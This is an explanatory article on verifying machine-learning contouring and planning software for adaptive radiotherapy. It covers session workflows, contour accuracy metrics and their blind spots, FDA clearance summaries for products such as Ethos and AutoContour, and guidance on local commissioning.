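# Verifying machine-learning contouring and planning tools in adaptive radiotherapy

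## What adaptive radiotherapy automates and where people check it

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, usually X-rays that a linear accelerator aims at the tumour from several directions. The radiation also harms healthy cells, so the dose must be high in the tumour and fall quickly around it. Most clinics spread the dose over daily sessions, or fractions, for a few weeks. In that time, bladders fill and empty, tumours shrink, and patients lose weight. Adaptive radiotherapy redraws the anatomy and revises the treatment to follow these changes. Software does most of the redrawing and recalculating, some of it with machine learning, and clinicians have to correct and approve the result. On the newest machines, they do this within minutes, while the patient lies on the treatment couch.

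### From image to dose

Planning begins with a CT scan and often an MRI scan. A radiation oncologist, the physician in charge of the treatment, uses these images to outline the clinical target volume (CTV), which is the visible tumour, or the site it was removed from, plus tissue likely to hold microscopic disease. Staff add a margin for movement, set-up error and other uncertainty to get the planning target volume (PTV). They also outline the organs at risk, the healthy tissue whose dose must stay within limits. For a tumour in the pelvis, these include the bladder, rectum and bowel.

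Software can propose many of these outlines (auto-contouring). Varian's AI Contouring, for example, does this for the planning stage. Trained professionals must review, edit and accept what it draws, according to the clearance summary released by the US regulator of medical devices (FDA, 2026).

The dose goals come next. Doses are measured in gray (Gy), a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues, 2025) describes prostate cancer treatment at the Charité hospital in Berlin, where clinicians prescribed 62 Gy in 20 fractions and required 98% of the PTV to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose. An optimisation program searches for beam shapes and intensities that meet such goals, and a second program computes the dose in every small element of the image.

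Each of those goals refers to a contour, and the optimiser has no other information about where the tumour is. If the contour leaves out part of the tumour, the optimiser can let the dose drop there, and tends to do so if a healthy organ lies next to it. If the contour includes a strip of rectum, that strip gets the full tumour dose. The dose figures don't show either error because the software computes them over the contoured volume, so a plan can meet all its goals and still miss part of the tumour.

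The margin around the target absorbs some contouring errors. In Amsterdam, Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues (2026), in *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer*, used 10 mm above the part of the target that includes the uterus and 7 mm around the rest, partly to allow for small drawing errors made during the session. The Berlin team used 5 mm around the prostate, reduced to 3 mm at the back, where the rectum lies. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) report in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* that standard bladder cancer treatment without adaptation needs more than 10 mm. Smaller margins spare healthy tissue, which is a large part of the case for adaptation, but they also leave less room for contouring errors.

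### Adapting between sessions and during them

In offline adaptation, staff take a new scan, draw new contours and make a new plan between sessions, with hours or days to do the work. Later fractions use the new plan. This suits slow changes such as weight loss, but not daily changes in bladder filling. For those, some clinics prepare a small library of plans for different bladder fillings and pick the best match each morning. The match can still be poor. Barten and colleagues cite a series in which 18% of patients on a plan library needed a new CT scan and a new plan.

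Online adaptive radiotherapy changes the plan during the session, using that day's image, while the patient stays in position. Two kinds of machine deliver most of these treatments. Varian's Ethos uses cone-beam CT, in which an X-ray source and a flat detector rotate around the patient. These images have low soft-tissue contrast, which makes structures hard to tell apart, as Physics World's *AI framework overcomes segmentation challenges for online adaptive radiotherapy* explains. An MR-linac, such as Elekta's Unity, combines an MRI scanner with a linear accelerator. It shows soft tissue much better, but sessions tend to be longer.

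*Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Cui, Chan and Zheng, 2026) describes in detail the two routes Unity offers. In "adapt to position", software shifts the planning CT to align it with the day's MRI and adjusts the plan to match. Nobody redraws the contours, and staff evaluate the dose on the old anatomy. In "adapt to shape", deformable registration warps the earlier image onto the new one and transfers the contours. Staff correct them, and the optimiser uses the day's anatomy.

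The second route takes much longer than the first. *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows* (Westerhoff, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,942 fractions in Utrecht and reports a mean of 15 minutes for prostate patients on the first route and 39 on the second. Registration, contour correction, planning and checks took 26 of those 39 minutes. Differences in dose per fraction explain part of the gap. A harder site takes longer still. *Quantifying the dosimetric impact of online daily adaptation for MR-guided RT* (Alshamrani, Chuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 65 minutes from entering the room to the end of treatment for the Manchester team's first five cervical cancer patients, with 15 minutes of contouring and 19 of planning and plan checks.

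### One session, step by step

When Ethos came to market, Varian said it could fit a whole adaptive treatment, including set-up, into a 15-minute slot, according to AuntMinnie's *Varian gets FDA nod for Ethos adaptive therapy unit*. Clinics have since timed these treatments. Malygina, Palm and Hecht (2026) reduced the median to 23 minutes for prostate cancer at Saarland University Medical Center, after automating one contour that staff had drawn by hand and installing a faster imager. The table gives median times from 744 cervical sessions in Amsterdam and 613 prostate sessions in Berlin. The two teams grouped the steps differently, and the medians for individual steps do not add up to the median total.

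| Step | What does the work | Amsterdam, minutes | Berlin, minutes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and first image | Cone-beam CT | 5.0 | – | Radiation therapist |
| Organ contours | Neural network | 1.4 | – | See next row |
| Influencer review | People | 10.0, with target review | 3.0 | Therapist in both |
| Target propagation and review | Deformable registration, then people | In the row above | 3.0 | Therapist in Amsterdam, oncologist in Berlin |
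| Scheduled and adapted plans | Dose calculation and optimisation | 2.6 | 6.0, with plan selection | See next row |
| Plan review and selection | People, with a secondary dose calculation | 3.7 | In the row above | Therapist in Amsterdam, oncologist and physicist in Berlin |
| Second image | Cone-beam CT | 1.8 | 6.0, with plan check and beam | Therapist in Amsterdam |
| Beam on | Accelerator | 2.7 | In the row above | – |
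| Whole session | | 33.0 | 24.0 | |

Radiation therapists, who run the machine, start the session by positioning the patient and taking the first image. They judge whether the image is good enough to draw contours on. The software then outlines a few organs near the target. Varian calls these influencer structures because the software uses their contours to guide how it transfers the target contour to the day's image. For cervical cancer, they are the bladder, rectum and uterus.

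Staff first review the influencers, the organs that guide the target contour. The Amsterdam therapists corrected them where they were off by more than a few millimetres, and took most care over the uterus because it is itself part of the target. The software then propagates the target from the planning CT, using the corrected organs as a guide, so an influencer error missed in the first review can shift the target contour too. The target review that follows is the second chance to catch it. The Amsterdam rule was to correct a target contour when the deviation reached beyond the PTV, though staff often corrected smaller deviations too.

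These two reviews were the longest and most variable steps in the Amsterdam session. Review times for half of the sessions fell within an 8.3-minute range, and review time correlated strongly with the length of the whole session (rank correlation 0.73). The software had taken under a minute and a half to produce the organ contours being checked. Because the patient's anatomy keeps moving during the review, the extra time that careful checking takes also reduces accuracy.

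The system makes two plans from the approved contours. The scheduled plan is the original plan recalculated on the day's anatomy, and the adapted plan is a new one optimised for that anatomy. Computing the dose for either plan requires a map of tissue density. In sessions with standard cone-beam CT, the software makes this map, called a "synthetic CT", by warping the planning CT onto the day's image. The synthetic CT can escape review, because the operator never sees it in the workflow that *CBCT-based online adaptive radiotherapy of the bladder* describes. The Berlin team did check it for plausibility by looking at the body outline and the dense structures.

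The choice between the scheduled and adapted plans is usually clear. Clinicians in Berlin used the adapted plan in 95% of fractions. Those in Amsterdam used the scheduled plan in only one of 744 sessions, because the adapted plan spread too much dose outside the planning target volume (PTV). Independent software also recalculates the dose to check the plan.

The second image, taken perhaps 20 minutes after the first, shows whether the contours still match the anatomy. In 60 of the Amsterdam sessions (8.1%), part of the uterus had moved outside the PTV. Therapists could shift the alignment or let the patient empty her bladder or release rectal gas. In five sessions the uterus was so far out that they restarted the whole workflow. A third image, taken after irradiation, still showed part of the uterus outside the PTV in 27 of 57 corrected sessions, though over the whole series it was usually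 only a small region at the top of the organ.

Who approves the contours and plans depends on the hospital and the country, and "physician review" can mean that a physician is at the console, is on call by phone, or checks the case afterwards. Guberina and colleagues describe the current systems as assistants whose contours need approval from a qualified clinician, and whose new plans need approval from both a physician and a medical physicist. In Berlin, both approved the plan. In Amsterdam, an oncologist and a physicist attended every session of the first patient. Later patients had five supervised sessions, after which therapists ran the treatment alone and called for help under a traffic-light protocol. The oncologist checked the target contours of sessions 6 to 10 offline. Utrecht also moved to therapist-led sessions with an oncologist and a physicist on call, though Westerhoff and colleagues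 note that the law may prevent this elsewhere.

### What "AI" refers to

Of the steps above, only organ contouring clearly depends on machine learning. *Evaluating CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Pancreatic Cancer Using Synthetic CBCT Data* describes the Ethos model for the abdomen as a static convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model that learns from examples. "Static" means that the same model runs at every session, regardless of the corrections staff made at earlier ones. Further processing removes stray fragments and smooths the outlines.

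The target contour normally comes from deformable registration, a calculation on two images of the same patient that needs no training data. Berlin also tried a variant without registration for the target. The software drew the prostate and seminal vesicles as influencers, then built the target from them by adding margins and combining shapes, so the learned contours almost entirely determined the target. A physician who wanted to change the target could not edit it directly and had to change the organ contours instead.

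The plan comes from optimisation. Cui and colleagues describe an engine that takes the clinic's goals in order of priority, monitors intermediate plans and adjusts the optimiser's objectives to improve the overall score. The engine can use past data through RapidPlan, a module that predicts achievable doses, but in the 2025 version these predictions rank below the clinic's goals. For Unity, Cui and colleagues describe only registration and optimisation steps.

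Published accounts use the term "AI" more loosely. Barten and colleagues refer in their abstract to corrections to "AI-generated contours", but those corrections included targets produced by registration. *Dosimetric Validation of Ethos Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* lists "AI-based synthetic-CT generation" among the system's components, whereas Cui and colleagues describe a warped planning CT for standard images and direct use of the day's image for the newer HyperSight imager. Different software versions may explain some of this discrepancy. Still, a clinic cannot tell from the label alone which technique it is checking, and the techniques fail in different ways. A neural network can make errors on an organ unlike those it was trained on, while registration can only stretch what was already in the planning scan.

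### Measuring a contour and reading a dose

To say how good a contour is, researchers compare it with a reference, usually one that an expert drew. The Dice coefficient is twice the volume the two contours share, divided by the sum of their volumes:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For distance measures, software takes each point on one surface and finds the nearest point on the other. The average of these distances is the mean distance to agreement, and the largest is the Hausdorff distance. Because a single stray point can inflate the Hausdorff distance, many studies report the 95th percentile, which excludes the largest 5% of distances. The FDA summary for AI Contouring relies on Dice and an average surface distance.

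Dose is summarized with values from the dose–volume histogram, a curve showing how much of a structure receives at least a given dose. D98% is the dose that at least 98% of the volume receives, effectively the minimum dose after excluding the 2% that receives the least. V40Gy is the share of an organ that receives 40 Gy or more. A plan should give targets a high D98% and organs at risk a low V40Gy.

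These measures can mislead. Suppose the true CTV is a sphere of 30 mm radius and two contours of it are wrong. One is 1 mm too small all round, and the other is correct except that it misses a cap 10 mm deep on one side.

The shrunken ball keeps (29/30)³ = 0.903 of the volume, so its Dice coefficient is 2 × 0.903 / 1.903 = 0.95. Cutting a cap of depth h from a ball of radius R removes h²(3R − h)/4R³ of the volume, which here is 100 × 80 / 108,000 = 0.074. The remaining ball has 0.926 of the volume, so its Dice coefficient is 2 × 0.926 / 1.926 = 0.96.

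| Measure | 1 mm too small all round | 10 mm cap missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mean distance from the true surface | 1.0 mm | 0.8 mm |
| 95th-percentile distance from the true surface | 1 mm | 7 mm |
| True target outside a PTV with a 5 mm margin | None | 2.0% |

The truncated contour is the more dangerous error, but it gets a better Dice score and a better mean distance than the shrunken one. With a 5 mm margin, the shrunken contour still covers the whole tumour with 4 mm to spare. The truncated contour leaves a piece 5 mm deep outside the PTV, on the same side every day if the software repeats its mistake. The 95th-percentile distance distinguishes the two errors, but it does not reveal an error confined to less than 5% of the surface.

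It works better to measure only the area with the error. Guberina and colleagues averaged the distance to agreement over chosen segments of 1 to 25 cm² instead of over the whole target. The missing cap covers about 19 cm² of the sphere, and the mean distance over that area alone is 5 mm.

Like the whole-contour scores, the dose figures miss the truncation. The part of the true target outside the PTV is 1.97% of the whole, just under the 2% that D98% disregards. If the dose is adequate everywhere inside the PTV, D98% therefore passes even when calculated on the true target. During a session the true target is unknown, and the console reports D98% for the truncated contour, which the plan has already been optimised to cover.

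## Reading a regulatory clearance

A hospital choosing contouring or planning software can start with what the manufacturer told the regulator. Much of this is public in the United States, where the FDA posts a letter and a summary for most cleared products. In the summary, the company describes the intended use, the tests it ran and the score required to pass. A pass shows only that the product reached that score in those tests.

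### Clearance by comparison

Most radiotherapy software reaches the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a product already legally on sale. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new product must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the manufacturer's data show that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA usually decides within 90 days, normally without inspecting the manufacturer first.

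High-risk devices go through premarket approval instead, which requires the company to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on an earlier product. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* defends the lighter 510(k) route as proportionate to the risk, and adds that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year face a recall in the two more serious classes. That figure covers devices of every kind, and it would not include a contour error that a therapist fixes at the console without reporting it.

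For contouring software, the predicate is often the previous version of the same product. Varian compared Ethos Treatment Planning 2.0 with version 1.1, and Limbus AI compared Limbus Contour 1.8 with version 1.7. Radformation did the same with the fourth and fifth versions of AutoContour. The regulator therefore mostly checks whether the new version is as good as the last one, but a clinic needs to know whether it is good enough for its own patients and images.

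### What the product codes cover

FDA assigns devices three-letter product codes that indicate which functions a clearance covers. Contouring software usually has the code QKB, for radiological image processing in radiotherapy. According to FDA's *TPLC*, a database that follows products from clearance to recall, QKB excludes plan optimisation and primary dose calculation. A QKB clearance therefore provides no evidence about the plan a clinic builds on the contours.

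The definition also excludes "adaptive AI algorithms", meaning algorithms that continue learning while in use. A network with fixed weights can have the code QKB and still be used in adaptive radiotherapy. Devices with this code may also do more than contouring. AccuContour (K251351), from the Chinese company Manteia, also generates synthetic CT images for dose calculation, and a contour score provides no evidence about the quality of those images.

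Planning systems have the code MUJ, and linear accelerators have the code IYE. The US device database entry *Ethos Treatment Planning* (AccessGUDID) lists both codes for Varian's planning software. The networks that outline organs during an Ethos session therefore came to market as part of a planning system, and a search under QKB alone will miss them.

### The Ethos summary, line by line

The FDA cleared Ethos Treatment Planning 2.0 (K232923) on April 30, 2024, together with a companion product for managing treatments. Innolitics, a consultancy, republishes clearance documents, including the text of Varian's summary.

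Varian first lists the changes since version 1.1, which include contouring models for more parts of the body, an improved way of propagating the target contour, a new optimiser for beam angles and dose calculation directly on images from the newer HyperSight cone-beam scanner. The company calls all of these minor enhancements, where "minor" refers to how much the software has changed from the previous version. It also assigns the software a "major" level of concern, because a hidden flaw could directly cause serious injury or death. A clinic should plan its own testing around that risk rather than the size of the changes.

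Varian submitted no clinical tests. All the contouring evidence it reports comes from stored scans, 4,769 for training the networks and 1,045 for testing them. The company divided the scans by patient, so no patient appears in both sets. Otherwise, a network could score well by recognising a patient from its training set.

The mix of images matters more for online work, because Ethos draws contours on cone-beam CT during a session. Cone-beam images made up 398 (38%) of the test scans but only 734 (15%) of the training scans. Varian does not report separate results for cone-beam and planning scans. If it tested a model on both together, good contours on the sharper planning scans could offset weaker ones on cone-beam images.

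The patients are a broad group. Varian reports 1,192 with pelvic scans and 1,173 with head and neck scans, and mentions patients whose prostate or uterus had been removed, as well as images with catheters, implants and contrast agents. About 90% of the scans show the patient lying face up, head first. The largest share came from the United States. A clinic that treats many patients after prostate surgery can tell that the data included such cases, but not how many or how well the software performed on them.

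Anatomy specialists followed published guidelines to draw one set of reference contours for each training image. Disagreement between experts is the natural standard for judging a machine's errors, but it cannot be measured from a single set. In the pelvis, experts can differ by several millimetres over where an organ ends.

Varian tested the models in two stages. It first used the Dice coefficient to pick out promising ones, with published results as a benchmark. Radiation oncologists, physicists and dosimetrists (the staff who prepare plans) from several countries then judged how much adjustment each contour needed. A model could go into the product only if its contours needed minor or no adjustment in at least 80% of test cases.

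Varian does not give the number of raters or define "minor" in millimetres. The ratings also measure how much effort a contour takes to correct, not how dangerous the error is. Varian used them to estimate how much contouring time the software would save. A missing cap on one side of the target may take only a few strokes to repair, but it can leave tumour outside the high-dose region if nobody repairs it. A ragged bladder outline far from the target can take minutes to tidy without changing the dose.

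### What an 80% threshold allows

A model that only just passed would need larger corrections in 20% of cases, or 4 sessions in a 20-fraction course like the Berlin prostate treatments.

Four is an average, and one patient's sessions are not a random sample of test cases. If errors occurred independently in each session, about 37% of patients would have more than four affected sessions. In practice, errors probably cluster by patient, since someone with an unusual rectum or a hip implant may need large corrections every day while another patient needs none.

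The allowance grows when several organs matter. Cervical cancer sessions in Amsterdam used the bladder, rectum and uterus as influencer structures. If the threshold applies to each organ separately, each organ only just meets it, and the errors are independent, all three contours would be nearly right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of sessions. In the other 49%, or about 10 of 20 fractions, staff would have to make at least one larger correction before the software moved the target.

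The calculation uses the minimum performance required for release, not measured performance, and the real models may do far better. It shows how much work a model could leave to the reviewer while still meeting the threshold. A clinic that plans staffing and session lengths on clearance alone has no assurance that the reviewer's workload will be any lighter.

### How other companies set the bar

Other manufacturers publish more numbers. The table compares the Ethos tests with those of two contouring products under product code QKB, both now owned by Radformation.

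| | Ethos Treatment Planning 2.0 | Limbus Contour 1.8 | AutoContour RADAC V5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | K232923, April 2024 | K241837, October 2024 | K260509, March 2026 |
| Test scans | 1,045 in total | At least 10 per structure | 49 per CT structure on average, plus 5 to 62 from outside sources |
| Source of reference contours | Anatomy specialists | Experts at several institutions; a radiation oncologist reviewed them | Two physicists, one dosimetrist, three radiation therapists |
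| Rule for passing | Minor or no adjustment in at least 80% of cases | Lower 95% bound of Dice no worse than the published mean minus one standard deviation | Mean Dice of 0.80, 0.65 or 0.50 for large, medium or small structures; average reviewer score of at least 3 out of 5 |

Limbus AI took its thresholds from other people's published models, so they are lower for organs that are harder to contour. According to FDA's posted summary, the brain had to reach 0.988 and the coeliac artery only 0.26. For bowel on MRI scans taken for brachytherapy, in which clinicians place a radiation source inside the body, the mean was 0.56 and the lower bound 0.39, which passed because the threshold was 0.31. A pass means that the software is not much worse than earlier software on the same organ, so a poor result can pass if the earlier software was also poor.

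Both companies print a "95%" lower bound next to each Dice score, and the two bounds measure different things. Limbus AI tested the bladder on ten cone-beam scans and got a mean of 0.959 with a standard deviation of 0.042. Its bound follows from the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average:

0.959 − 2.262 × 0.042 / √10 = 0.929

For the bladder on planning CT, Radformation reports a mean of 0.93, a standard deviation of 0.18 and a bound of 0.63. With 50 test scans, the Limbus method would give about 0.88. The published figure fits another formula:

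0.93 − 1.645 × 0.18 = 0.63

This second bound estimates how low a single patient's score may fall. If the scores follow a bell curve, 19 in 20 should lie above it. Scores often don't follow one, and for one coronary artery the bound is −0.11, which is impossible for a Dice score. Still, this bound is the more useful of the two for a therapist, who sees one patient at a time. Comparing 0.929 directly with 0.63 would overstate the difference between the products, because the Limbus result would be 0.89 on the single-patient formula.

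Radformation decides what passes using averages rather than its bound, and averages can hide complete failures. In the AutoContour test results that FDA posted, the eighth thoracic vertebra had a mean Dice of 0.82 on 20 outside scans, well above its limit of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Clinical reviewers gave it 4.4 out of 5. If the software had missed the bone entirely in three scans and contoured it almost perfectly in the other 17, the results would be almost exactly those numbers. Anyone who looked would easily see such an error, and a clinic would want to know how often to expect it.

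A model that misses a numerical limit can also be accepted on its reviewers' scores. Radformation states that one MRI structure missed its Dice limit and that it accepted the model because experts gave it an average of 3.9. The structure was again the bowel for brachytherapy, which scored 0.50 against a limit of 0.65 on seven scans. The company's results table shows a second shortfall that the text does not mention. The trigone, a small region at the base of the bladder, scored 0.56 against the same limit, with a reviewers' average of 4.2. Accepting such models may well be reasonable, because experts can find a contour usable even if it overlaps poorly with someone else's drawing, but it makes the numerical limit a guide rather than a requirement.

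### Inherited evidence

Equivalence lets evidence for one product carry over to the next. For example, AutoContour version 5 added bladder, prostate and rectum contours on cone-beam CT, using models from Limbus Contour. Radformation does not include these models among the structures for which it gives new accuracy results, so they seem to fall under its rule for unchanged models. That rule requires the new program to reproduce the old program's contours with a Dice coefficient above a threshold of 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the size of the structure, and a Hausdorff distance of at most 3 mm.

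This is a sensible test of whether the transfer worked, but it would repeat any error that Limbus Contour already made. The evidence for accuracy is still the original Limbus test, with ten cone-beam scans per organ. In the full results table, which Innolitics reproduces, the rectum scored 0.963 on cone-beam images and 0.887 on planning CT, and the prostate scored 0.961 and 0.934. One would expect lower scores on cone-beam images because they are much harder to read. The difference may come from the choice of patients or the way the experts drew the reference contours, but ten scans are too few to identify the cause. A clinic that buys the 2026 product for daily images would do well to check its accuracy on its own patients.

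### Who may use it, and for what

The indications for use define what a clearance covers, so small differences in wording matter. Limbus AI lists "aiding adaptive therapy" among the purposes of its software. Radformation says AutoContour helps treatment planners "in preparation for" planning and does not mention adaptation. The Finnish company MVision excluded real-time adaptive planning in the labelling for its 2021 submission (K212915). A hospital that had excellent results with that product on planning scans would still have had no cleared basis for running it with the patient on the couch.

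The intended users listed in a clearance also matter. Limbus Contour is for trained radiation oncologists, dosimetrists and physicists, while AutoContour is for all trained radiation oncology personnel. In Amsterdam and Utrecht, radiation therapists came to lead the adaptive sessions, with other staff on call. Those hospitals used other systems, and a clinic that wanted to copy their staffing with different software would have to check whether that software's label allows it.

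Limbus Contour has no image viewer. It writes its contours to a file, which staff open in another company's program to review and edit them. The quality of that review depends on a display that the Limbus tests did not cover.

### When the software changes

A clearance applies to a specific version, and versions change quickly. FDA cleared the fifth version of AutoContour in March 2026. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the sixth as cleared in August, 28 days after Radformation applied. A clinic that took a few months to buy the software might have read the summary for one version and installed another.

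Product names add to the confusion, because two later clearances, both from 2026, carry the Ethos name but concern the treatment machine. In January, FDA cleared version 5.0 of the Ethos Radiotherapy System, with a couch that can tilt and rotate, manual entry of beam-hold instructions and limited maintenance access for hospital engineers. In August, it added non-cancerous conditions such as osteoarthritis and plantar fasciitis to the indications, according to the text on Innolitics. Varian lists no change to AI contouring in either clearance, and neither updates the 2024 contouring evidence, despite the later dates and higher version number.

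Normally, a manufacturer must decide whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, submit a new 510(k). In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For a contouring network, the plan might allow retraining on more scans, provided the new model meets agreed limits on a fixed test set.

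MIM Software, which holds more QKB clearances than any other company, has such a plan in its 2026 clearance. The written limits are strict. A company that departs from its plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness must go back to FDA, which treats failure to do so as adulteration and misbranding, both legal offences. The records for AutoContour's sixth version and FDA's clearance of Limbus Contour show no authorised plan, so those companies remain under the ordinary rule.

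With a plan of this kind, improvements can reach the clinic sooner, and the regulator has agreed the tests beforehand, which is better than leaving the company to judge each change alone. But an authorised change produces no new 510(k) summary, so the hospital has to learn of it from the company's release notes and then decide what to test again.

### The reviewer in the rules

All these products depend on somebody checking the output. To test Ethos, Limbus Contour and AutoContour, the companies ran the software on stored scans and compared its contours with reference contours. Varian and Radformation also asked experts to grade the contours. None of the three companies describes a test in which staff had to find errors under time pressure, or reports how many errors staff missed. The expert grading comes closest, but those experts were asked to judge contours, whereas a therapist with a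 patient on the couch has to notice unprompted that something is wrong.

Manufacturers do test users on tasks other than finding contour errors. For the January 2026 Ethos machine, whose new features were the couch, the beam hold and the maintenance access, Varian asked radiation therapists to try the system and reports that they all completed their tasks without critical errors. The same method could measure how many therapists notice a rectum contour that stops two slices short. The Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated planning tool, is a rare case where developers planted errors for reviewers to find.

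In its 2023 guidance HTE11, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, allowed hospitals to use nine AI contouring products, including Limbus Contour, while they gather more evidence. Hospitals may use them only if a healthcare professional reviews the contours. This condition is prudent because NICE judged the evidence promising but incomplete. It also moves the remaining risk onto the professional, and the guidance sets no standard for how many errors that person should catch.

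Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions belongs to class IIa, or to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must also prepare a clinical evaluation and keep collecting data once the product is in use. These requirements go further than the American comparison with a predicate device, but less of the evidence is public, because the regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class. A European clinic may therefore need to read the American summary of the same product or ask the company for its files.

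The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Under Article 14, the provision most relevant to reviewers, manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and override their output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to correct it too little. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness is a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still miss a truncated contour, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often that happens.

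These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

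## Testing a contouring tool on local patients before use

A tool that passed its manufacturer's tests can still contour poorly in another hospital, because the hospital's scanner, patients and rules for where an organ ends may differ from those in the test data. Clinics therefore test a tool themselves before using it on patients, which is called commissioning. The most detailed instructions for contouring tools are in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), which covers British practice. The college's recommendations also appear in a journal article, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay et al., 2026).

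### The procedure

The college wants oncologists, physicists, dosimetrists, radiographers and IT staff to plan the tests together. They define what the tool is for, collect at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, and choose reference contours. They then compare the tool's contours with the reference, calculate how the differences affect the dose, time the editing, and have clinicians review the contours. The results determine the "scope of use", which lists the organs, scans, treatments and patients for which the clinic accepts the tool, and those it excludes.

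The college lists three checks as "optimal" rather than mandatory: testing the tool on another hospital's data, comparing it with the variation between experts, and checking whether the planning margins still suit the new contours. The last looks too important to be optional in adaptive treatment, where margins are small.

Other professional bodies agree on the need for local testing. *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024), from the European radiotherapy society and the American association of medical physicists, makes 19 graded statements about AI in radiotherapy, including on contouring, adaptive treatment and software updates. AAPM's Task Group Report 332 (2025) explains how physicists can validate "black box" systems independently of the vendor. At ESTRO's 2026 congress, Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna argued that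 commissioning should identify the conditions in which a tool fails as well as measure its average score. His abstract, published by ESTRO (2026), also recommends a period in "shadow mode", in which the tool runs on current patients but clinicians don't use its output for treatment. American recommendations may follow, as ASTROnews' *Spring Issue, Vol 29, No. 2* (2026) reports that a task force has the job of developing shared principles for evaluation and commissioning.

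Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues (2025) give more specific advice in *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, which they wrote after comparing six commercial products at a hospital in Perth, Australia.

| | Royal College of Radiologists | Rusanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | At least 20 per clinical protocol | As many as reasonably achievable |
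| Reference | A consensus contour, or clinical contours that at least two clinicians have checked | Consensus of at least three experts; failing that, peer-reviewed or ordinary clinical contours |
| Limits for overlap and distance | No agreed thresholds | No universal threshold; disagreement between experts can set the limit |
| Clinicians' scores | The clinic chooses a scale | A five-point scale, with human contours mixed in and the source hidden |
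| Dose | Plans made on the tool's contours, compared with the reference | Three separate tests |

Neither document gives a pass mark for any organ, so a clinic that follows their advice still has to decide for itself how good a bladder contour must be.

### Which patients to include

The college distinguishes tools that draw an organ badly in most patients from tools that usually draw it well but occasionally fail. Twenty cases are plenty for finding the first kind. Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested RayStation's contouring on 18 to 21 patients per body site at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston (*Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*). The breast contours had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.66, and in one patient the software outlined a shoulder as the breast. The hospital rejected the breast model, as it had in the previous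 version.

Occasional failures are harder to find, because a random sample may include none of the patients in whom they occur. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues therefore deliberately included difficult cases in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (2026). They ran RatoGuide, a Japanese product, on 69 patients, 39 of whom had something unusual in the scan. In ten prostate patients with standard anatomy, the reviewers found no failed contours of the bladder, rectum or seminal vesicles. In 24 patients with a gel spacer, a lot of rectal gas or an artificial hip, they found three failed contours of the bladder, four of the rectum and nine of the seminal vesicles. In the chest, the aorta contour failed in 10% of typical patients and in 60% of those with a pacemaker or a collapsed lung.

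Routine scanning practices can affect contours as much as unusual anatomy. In *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the causes of the worst contours in 111 abdominal patients, many of whom had been given barium to make the stomach visible on CT. Patients with barium accounted for 21 of Radformation's 25 worst stomach contours and 10 of Limbus's 12, and all 31 of these contours left out part of the stomach. Both companies have since released newer versions, but a hospital that gives its patients barium still needs barium scans in its test set.

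### Whose contour counts as correct

The easiest reference to obtain is the contour a clinician drew for the patient's actual treatment, but it may not be a good one. The review *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* cites a study in which peer review led to changes in 38.5% of head and neck cases, with major changes in 22.5%. If only one person drew the reference, the score partly measures whether the tool's contours match that person's habits.

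Suppose two experts outline a round organ with a radius of about 20 mm. One draws the edge at 19 mm and the other at 21 mm. Their Dice coefficient with each other is

2 × 19³ / (19³ + 21³) = 0.85

A tool that draws the edge at exactly 20 mm scores 0.92 against the smaller contour and 0.93 against the larger, and moving the edge to raise one score lowers the other. A tool that scores 0.98 against the first expert has mostly learned to draw like that expert, which is useful only if the expert is right.

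A consensus contour reduces this problem. The usual method, STAPLE, estimates how reliable each expert's contour is and combines the contours into a most probable outline. It can't remove an error that all the experts share. The combined outline also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, so a clinic should keep the individual contours too.

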